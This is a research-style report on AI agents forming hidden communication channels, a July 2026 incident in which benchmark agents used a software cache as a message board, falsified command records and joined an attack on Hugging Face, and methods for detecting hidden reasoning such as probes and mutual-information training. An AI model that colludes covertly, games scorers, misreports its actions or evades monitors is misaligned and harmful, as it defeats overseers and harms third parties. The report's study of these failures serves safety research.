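Some models may have crossed a capability threshold, as Dineen and colleagues suggest, but the others failed for different reasons. Sonnet's accuracy was below chance because the monitor rejected most of its final messages, and each rejection counted as a miss. Most of Luna's messages passed the monitor, but the receiver never learned anything from them. Opus succeeded in three of ten games. In one of those, it used a code based on initial letters, which the receiver could usually read even without its history.

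### Rewriting the messages

Paraphrasing is the obvious defence. In Roger and Greenblatt's 2023 experiments, it cut the hidden information in each answer to below the 2 bits needed to communicate a choice among four connections.

The researchers first had a separate Sol agent reword the final messages of the ten Sol games. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%, still well above chance.

They then ran three new games in which the paraphraser reworded every message from the first round onward. The sender remembered its own wording, the receiver saw only the reworded version, and neither knew about the paraphraser. The agents learned more slowly, but their accuracy after 60 rounds was 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, compared with 100% in three matched games without rewording. They had apparently found differences between messages that rewording did not remove.

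Some of those differences were factual. The paraphraser was told to preserve the meaning, but it sometimes turned logs that were available for review into logs under active review. In only 10 of the 48 final checks across the three games did the original and reworded versions state the same facts and stay within the report. The receiver was right on nine of those ten with its history and on two without it. Ten checks are too few to show how well a code can survive a perfectly faithful paraphraser, though Motwani and colleagues had already proved that such a paraphraser can leave a channel open. A defence can look better when tested against a code that formed without it than against agents that learn while it is running.

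### The message board of July 2026

Unlike the simulated security game, the Hugging Face incident involved real systems and many more agents. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident, and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

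OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into using the specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal repository and could all see its cache.

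On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave text in the cache and posted a request for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the cache as a message board. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

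The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark scored them. They had worked out within hours how to calculate the flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't earned. They hoped data on Hugging Face would show them how this scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. An AI classifier labeled the scorer as the primary motive for about 60 of them, though METR had no time to check these labels in detail.

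As far as METR could tell, the agents were wrong about the check. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include it, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated on the first evening.

### Whether the agents disguised their messages

The board was a covert channel because the agents used a software cache to hold conversations, and one of them called it a "covert mailbox". But the messages were mostly readable shorthand, written in capital letters and underscores with openings such as ASK, ANSWER or URGENT. Investigators sometimes found them hard to follow because of missing context and heavy abbreviation, not disguise.

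Two practices could be mistaken for secrecy. The agents split files into thousands of encoded pieces because each entry could hold only a short text. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents also began to sign messages cryptographically. A signature proves who wrote a message and leaves the text readable. Nineteen agents signed 429 messages that day.

Of the nearly 4,500 files that the investigators decoded, 28 were in a format that encryption software typically produces. METR lists these files but doesn't explain what they were for.

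The agents tried to hide things from the scorer. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of the commands an agent had run, though all the ones investigators found were small tests. Some agents also wrote bland descriptions for their malicious uploads to Hugging Face. The agents often reasoned about automated security checks, but they reasoned about how to evade people only rarely and weakly.

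A search found no agents that planned to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that reasoning. METR tentatively suggests that because OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning, the models may have learned to ignore the possibility of a scorer reading it.

Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading in these searches, and METR found them unreliable and inclined to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they studied. A search for suspicious statements would also have missed a code like the one in the security game, which uses ordinary wording. But the agents had little reason to develop such a code, since nobody was stopping them from writing openly.

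### What training had to do with it

Training probably contributed to the incident, but there is no evidence that pressure from a monitor did. OpenAI researchers told METR that their models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. According to CyberScoop's article *OpenAI*, the company also says the behaviour emerged in its research environment more than two months before the incident. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI's timeline starts on May 7 with a new training run. He suspected this run was the key to what went wrong, because such runs reward a model for getting results.

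OpenAI gave a similar explanation, blaming four patterns quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's article *OpenAI*: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes reward hacking as a common problem in training, and persistence as valuable but capable of making misalignment worse. None of the four is a reaction to being penalised by a monitor.

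The METR investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the public record does not show that a penalty taught these agents to communicate or to hide anything. The record doesn't rule out some influence, but the agents sent their messages openly and left their reasoning unaltered, which is not what one would expect from models that had learned to hide from a monitor.

### From one model that hides to several that collude

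Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, warn that making single agents safe does not guarantee that a group of them will be safe, and list collusion among the reasons. For hiding by a single model to grow into secret collusion that nobody designed, four conditions have to hold:

1. The agents share a reward, and hidden information raises it.
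2. Exchanging that information openly costs them something.
3. Training or interaction can find a code.
4. The partner can read it.

### A reward that hidden information raises

The games met the first condition by design, and it was essential. In 30 games where Sonnet sent and Sol received, accuracy was 65% with feedback and exactly 25% without it. When the researchers replaced the feedback with scores drawn at random from earlier rounds, accuracy was 24%.

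The July agents had separate tasks and no shared score, so helping another agent earned them nothing directly. But they faced a common obstacle, and a general cheat would have helped all of them. Many also seemed willing to help regardless. Agents that expected to fail volunteered for experiments that would end their own runs, and one concluded, "Sacrifice rational." An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the models to collaborate in some settings, which might explain this willingness. Agents may therefore coordinate on much weaker incentives than a shared reward.

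The other half of the condition is harder to meet. Most teams of agents can tell each other what they know, so a hidden message adds nothing. It helps only when a rule bars them from sharing information that the task requires, as in the security game. Dineen and colleagues give the example of two agents planning a military evacuation, where one knows enemy positions that the other isn't cleared to see. Agents that work for different companies could often be in a similar position, but nobody has measured how often.

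### A cost for talking openly

In the security game, a blocked message scored 0 for that round, so an agent that disclosed the finding openly would earn nothing whenever the monitor caught it. A pair that kept the finding secret would earn 0.25 on average, and a pair with a working code earned 0.99. The same ordering of rewards makes hidden cheating attractive to a single model under a penalty.

This condition was missing in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but decided the evaluation did not have to stop. On July 6, after an outage and a security investigation, OpenAI replaced the repository and wiped the messages. This did not change the weights of the models that wrote them, and new agents had built another board within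 two days of the restart.

A developer might respond to such an incident by penalising anything that looks like a message board in training. The experiments on single models suggest that the agents could then stop communicating or find a less visible way to do it. Neither study tests this, which is the largest gap in the argument from hidden reasoning to hidden collusion. The games involved a monitor but no training, and no one has shown that the July agents were trained against a monitor of their messages.

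### A code within reach

Small codes are easy to find. Four sentences can stand for four values in only 24 ways. If the sender sticks to one of these codes, a receiver can learn it without understanding language, by starting with no expectations and ruling out whatever the feedback contradicts. The researchers calculate that such a receiver would be right 71% of the time after four rounds and 97% after eight.

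Free writing is harder because there are so many possible sentences. A receiver that treated each new sentence as unrelated to the last would stay at 25%. The channel can form only if the sender repeatedly uses similar wording and the receiver notices the similarity, and language models are good at both.

Larger codes were harder to learn. In a further test, a fixed sender used 16 sentences in an order that went against the receiver's expectations, and accuracy rose from 3% to 69% over 24 rounds. With 64 sentences, it rose from 0% to 3%, though the sender had time to use only 24 of them. Interaction on this scale can produce a signal that carries a few bits. An agent could use it to identify a target or tell another agent to act now, but agents would need many such messages to share a detailed plan.

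### A partner that can read it

Separate agents have separate histories, unlike a single model reading its own notes. Copies of a model might overcome this difference because their shared weights could lead them to read the same meaning into a sentence from the start.

Separate copies of a model can sometimes agree on a code without any contact. Dineen and colleagues asked separate copies of Sol to match four sentences to four values, and openly invited them to coordinate. The table compares how well the copies agreed in advance with how well a new receiver did before any feedback, when the sender used the mapping favoured in both the sender and receiver roles. Chance is 25% in both columns.

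| Subject of the sentences | Agreement in separate queries | Accuracy at the start of play |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, from clear to stormy | 100% | 100% |
| Times of day | 82% | 97% |
| Compass directions | 100% | 59% |
| The inspection report | 65% | 25% |

With 64 sentences that combined weather, time and altitude, the copies still agreed 91% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. Two copies started at 91% accuracy with 64 meaningless strings of letters, perhaps because both sorted the strings alphabetically.

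But most people would choose these orders too, so the agreement may come more from common knowledge than from shared weights. The researchers ran these tests only on Sol, so they have no comparison with pairs of different models. Shared expectations can also cause errors. When the sender reversed parts of the usual weather order, new receivers got every answer wrong at first and needed about eight rounds to recover.

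In the security game, where the wording had no natural order, copies of Sol initially did no better than chance. By the end, Sol did almost as well with Terra, a different model, as with another copy of itself. The codes worked mainly for the pair that had developed them. When the researchers gave Sol the history of a different game with Sonnet, Sol's accuracy was only 33%. Sharing weights can therefore help agents coordinate at first, but it doesn't give them a shared code for every subject.

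The July agents didn't need a secret code to understand each other. METR noticed that they often understood very terse messages immediately, and suggested that this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two agents also came up with the idea of a personal mailbox separately, about five hours apart. Copies may therefore find it easy to follow each other's thinking.

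### Collusion without intent

Collusion sounds like something that agents must plan, but a hidden channel could form without a plan:

1. The sender has the secret in its context, so the secret can affect its wording even if the model isn't trying to convey anything.
2. The receiver's guesses are sometimes right, and it begins to associate certain wording with certain answers.
3. The sender sees which of its messages came before a success and writes similar ones again.

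Neither agent has to represent the result as a code or as a breach of the rules. Training could produce it by strengthening whichever habits score well, just as training can teach a single model to hide its cheating even if the model has no wish to deceive.

Some details of the first experiment fit this account. The senders did not know what earned points and never saw a guess. Even with no history, Sol's choices depended on the secret. For the value 0, it chose the same sentence 79 times out of 80. For the other values, it usually chose the option whose number on the list matched the secret, which gave the receiver no information because the list was in a new order each time. This might have been a clumsy attempt to signal, but reading the number 2 may also make a model more likely to pick option 2.

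Other evidence suggests that the agents acted intentionally. In the security game, the senders knew exactly what earned points. Four of the 320 final messages from Sol and Terra began with words whose initials spelled the malicious connection's name, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. In July, many agents described what they were doing and wrote that it was outside their task. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part, then decided to continue.

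In July, anyone who read the agents' reasoning at the right moment would have learned about the attack. But if a channel forms through habit and feedback, the reasoning may contain no plan for overseers to find.

### Whether the experiments paid for the leak

The strongest reason for caution in interpreting the games is that the team earned its points by leaking. The sender's instructions were to maximise the score while following the rules, but a pair that followed the rules could do no better than chance. Human employees might also bend a confidentiality rule if their pay depended on it and nobody had ever objected. On this view, the experiment shows that agents may break an instruction when they are rewarded for it, which is less surprising than two agents deciding to conspire.

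The controls support part of this objection, since no channel formed in the Sonnet games once the informative feedback was removed. The result is still a concern because rewarding agents for completing tasks also rewards leaks whenever the secret would help, even though developers rarely intend this. Neither the explicit instruction nor a monitor that approved each message prevented the leaks.

It is less clear how reliably such an incentive produces a channel. In an earlier confidential study that Dineen and colleagues ran with copies of Sol, only two of twenty games met their standard for a working channel. In another early study, where the instructions allowed the sender to signal, all seven games met that standard. But the two studies also differed in the public report, the monitor and the feedback to the sender, so permission to signal may not explain the gap. The researchers developed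 the security game from the earlier confidential study, and all ten Sol games succeeded, but they did not test which changes were responsible.

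## 2026: detecting and undoing hidden reasoning

By 2026, researchers had several ways to detect hidden reasoning and some ways to train a model to be more open again. All of these share the difficulty that if a developer uses a detector to decide what training reinforces, the model can learn to satisfy the detector, and a good score no longer shows that the model is behaving well.

As Korbak and colleagues pointed out, this can happen even if the detector's output is never used in the reward. Suppose a fifth of training runs produce an honest model and the rest produce one that hides its cheating. If a detector catches 90% of the models that hide their cheating and never flags an honest one, a developer who retrains until the detector finds nothing will end up with a cheating model about 29% of the time. At least one check therefore has to stay out of training decisions, as the held-back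 tests did in Zhou and Tao's experiments.

### Probes on models that fooled a text monitor

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether a model that hides its cheating in text still reveals it internally. The researchers trained open-weight models on a reward that combined success at the task with the score of a monitor that read the reasoning. They used two environments:

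- In a set of basic Python problems called MBPP, the model could solve each problem honestly or cheat.
- In a puzzle about the largest island in a grid, like the one lukemarks and colleagues had used, only cheating earned the reward.

The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while they kept cheating. The text monitor no longer caught them, but linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal activity, still flagged a large share of the cheating attempts. The probes read this activity as the model wrote its reasoning, so signs of cheating remained in the network even though the text looked harmless. This measure, called recall, ignores false alarms, so a probe that flagged everything would have perfect recall.

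The reward in these runs included the text monitor's score but not the probes' scores, so training did not directly reward evading the probes. *The Obfuscation Atlas* had shown that models can learn to evade a probe when its score is part of the reward. The ICML result is therefore encouraging for developers who keep the probe out of the reward, but it provides little evidence about what happens when they train against it.

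The researchers also found that when models cheated, their internal activity during reasoning became less connected to their activity during the answer. Another group tried to strengthen the connection between the written reasoning and the written answer.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

In October 2026, Anwar and colleagues proposed in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that developers reward reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

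Suppose a model solves a programming problem properly half the time and hard-codes the expected test answers the other half. Someone who has seen only the problem has one bit of uncertainty about which it will do, the amount that one yes-or-no question can settle. The mutual information between the reasoning and the program is one bit if the reasoning always reveals which program will follow, 0.53 bits if it points to the right one 90% of the time, and zero if it looks the same either way.

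RL already produces a group of attempts at each prompt, which makes the quantity fairly cheap to estimate. As before, let *q* be the prompt, *c* the reasoning and *o* the output. Each attempt earns

*log [ p(o | q, c) / average of p(o | q, c′) ] / length of o*

where *c′* stands for each piece of reasoning in the group in turn, including the attempt's own. In a group of four, an output might have a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the logarithm is about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four, the attempt would earn nothing.

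The model itself supplies all of these probabilities. Nobody has to label attempts as honest or cheating, and the reward doesn't depend on any monitor's verdict, so the model gets no feedback about how to fool a particular monitor. The method also caps the reward for the most informative quarter of each group, which focuses training on the attempts whose reasoning reveals least.

A model could increase this reward by inventing a private code in which two equally innocent phrases stand for two kinds of program. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far the model's output can differ from the starting model's, given the same prompt and reasoning. This discourages the model from giving old words new meanings but still lets it change which reasoning it writes. It can improve by *revelation*, where it behaves as before and its reasoning shows that behaviour, or by *replacement*, where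 it switches to different reasoning that leads to different behaviour.

Much the same group had already used mutual information to prevent hiding. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues added it to the reward while training 7-billion-parameter models against a text monitor. On Python problems, a model trained without the mutual information reward cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to hide and went back to cheating. With the added reward, cheating faded on the Python problems and never took hold on maths problems where any negative number counted as correct. In a third task, translating theorems into the proof-checking language Lean, the model only had to pass a syntax check, and cheating became less common but did not disappear.

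### Three damaged models

In the October study, Anwar and colleagues tested whether the same idea could repair a model afterwards, without any reward for the task. They tried it on models that had become harder to monitor for three different reasons.

The first was compression, in which they trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to give correct answers with less text. A language-model judge rated its reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained all the steps needed to reach the answer. On a set of hard science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The repair recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the savings in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% and kept 73%. This is the weakest evidence for the method, because the loss was small to begin with and a simple reward for longer reasoning was competitive here.

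The second model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, had learned to cheat on the Python problems and hide the cheating from a monitor. The table shows its behaviour before and after the repair. The third row shows its behaviour after training with the mutual-information reward but without the limit on changes to the output.

| Further training | Attempts that cheated | Attempts that solved the problem | Cheats flagged | Honest or failed attempts flagged |
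|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Full method | 27% | 49% | 37% | 4% |
| No limit on output changes | 11% | 21% | 55% | 20% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64% | 27% | 4% | 3% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheats. The researchers swapped reasoning between the old and new models and found that the new reasoning accounted for most of the gain in correct programs. The old model could already write correct code when given such reasoning but rarely reasoned that way itself, so the repair largely replaced one kind of reasoning with another. But about a quarter of the programs now failed even the visible tests, compared with under 3% before.

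Training documents alone taught the third model, a customer-support agent for a fictional company, to hide its reasoning. One set taught it to conceal product defects. Another described a monitor that read its reasoning and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found any sign of concealment. None of the documents contained an example of hidden reasoning, and nobody had penalised the model's reasoning in RL. The model still learned to deny defects without discussing them openly in its reasoning.

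Before the repair, this model denied a real defect in 56% of cases, and the monitor caught 40% of those denials. Afterwards it denied the defect in 25% of cases, and the monitor caught 93%. Undetected denials fell from about a third of cases to under 2%. Repair without the limit on output changes stopped the denials entirely. The limit preserves a model's old links between reasoning and output, which seems to have protected the programming model's competence and slowed the support agent's return to honesty.

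The method also helped with a model that nobody had damaged. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on harmful requests, then had monitors predict from part of its reasoning whether the answer would be safe. On one benchmark, balanced accuracy (50% is chance) rose from 64% to 75% for a text monitor and from 71% to 80% for a probe. On two others, the gains were 3 to 5 points. The reasoning became shorter on all three, so extra length can't explain the improvement.

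An easy way to make reasoning informative is to copy the final answer into it. When the researchers deleted the copies they could detect, the reasoning was almost as easy to monitor as before.

### What a model could still hide

Reasoning can be informative about an output without revealing the part that matters. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues split the quantity in two:

*information about the output = information about the misbehaviour + information about everything else in the output*

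Suppose a program can be either honest or a cheat, and can use either of two layouts, with all four combinations equally likely. Reasoning that reveals only the layout carries one bit of information about the output and none about the cheating. Revealing both would carry two bits and earn more reward, so the reward favors revealing the cheating, but a model can still earn a good part of it without doing so.

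The model also gets no reward for mentioning things it always does. If every attempt at a problem would contain the same cheat regardless of the reasoning, mentioning the cheat does not help predict the output. Mentioning a motive does not help either if the motive does not affect the present output, as with a goal the model would act on only later. Redwood Research worried that OpenAI's accidental grading might have suppressed rare remarks of this kind, and rewarding mutual information would not necessarily bring them back.

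A test with Qwen3-32B suggests that such thoughts do not reliably appear in a model's reasoning. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B prompts, half of which contained clues that the situation was a test, and counted how often its reasoning mentioned being evaluated. The model did so 12% of the time before the training, 28% after training with the strongest of three penalties on output changes, and 7% after training with the weakest. The researchers could not tell whether the training had made the model more open about noticing tests or more likely to notice them.

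Private codes are also still possible. The model's own probabilities determine the reward, so a code that only the model can decode counts as informative. The limit on output changes discourages new codes but would also preserve any code the starting model already used. The earlier paper acknowledges that the objective can encourage steganography and reports anecdotal evidence of this. It suggests calculating the probabilities with an outside model, which would favour reasoning that another model can read. But the model would then be trained to satisfy a particular reader, which the original method was meant to avoid.

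Anwar and colleagues also leave open how well the gains hold up under further training or against a model that tries to evade monitoring. A developer might continue with ordinary RL after the repair, which could damage the reasoning again.

### Translating internal activity into text

If a model doesn't write a thought down, developers have to look for it inside the network. A probe detects only what someone trained it to detect. The activation verbalizer that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview translates activations into text, so it can reveal things that developers didn't think to look for.

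Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how such a tool learns:

1. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives the numbers that record the model's internal activity at one point and writes a description of them.
2. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers.
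3. Training improves both copies according to how closely the reconstruction matches the original.

This process does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two copies are in much the same position as the sender and receiver in Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game, which settled on arbitrary symbols because they were rewarded only for success. The copies are more likely to use ordinary English because they start from a language model, but that English may not mean what it appears to mean.

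The descriptions became more informative during training on all three Claude models in the study. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and the researchers checked these findings with other methods. In another test, AI agents with the tool were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) also found internal reasoning that did not appear in the output, using a different technique that picks out the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

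Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported on December 3 that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. His team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason he gives for the work is that models leave less written evidence of their reasoning. He notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

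OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response.

If a developer penalised a model when translations of its internal activity looked worrying, training might shift that activity until the translations looked harmless, as Wong and colleagues saw with probes.

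### What each remedy requires

The remedies also differ in who can use them.

| Remedy | Access to the weights | A trusted reader | Control over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | Yes | No, but it needs labelled examples | Only to keep the probe out of it |
| Translated activity | Yes | Yes, to judge the descriptions | Only to keep the tool out of it |
| Mutual-information training | Yes | Yes, to read the improved reasoning | Yes |
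| Separate models or split updates, against feedback spillover | Yes | Yes, to read the reasoning | Yes |
| Paraphrasing between agents | No | Yes, to reword the messages | No |

For a closed model, only the developer can use the first four remedies without special arrangements. Outside auditors typically see only the reasoning and the output, so they depend on the developer to apply a remedy and to report honestly how it was used. Anyone running a team of agents can add a paraphraser, but the agents in Dineen and colleagues' security game learned to communicate despite one.

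The monitor best able to read coded reasoning may also be the hardest to trust. Anwar and colleagues prove that a monitor has no trouble interpreting a model's reasoning, even in code, if it predicts the model's outputs exactly as the model itself would. It can still misjudge whether those outputs are harmful. In practice, such a monitor would be another copy of the same model, which might share the model's bad habits or even collude with it.

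Developers who control training can reward mutual information, but this makes it less reliable as a detector. When Anwar and colleagues trained models against a monitor without rewarding mutual information, it was a good warning sign because it fell along with the monitor's accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the Python problems and 0.87 on maths. When they rewarded it, the correlations dropped to 0.35 and 0.04. The drop is partly good news, since mutual information stayed high and the monitor stayed fairly accurate, so there was less shared decline to measure. But a developer who trains on mutual information can no longer treat a high value as evidence that the model isn't hiding its reasoning, and needs a probe, a monitor or a set of tests that wasn't used in training.
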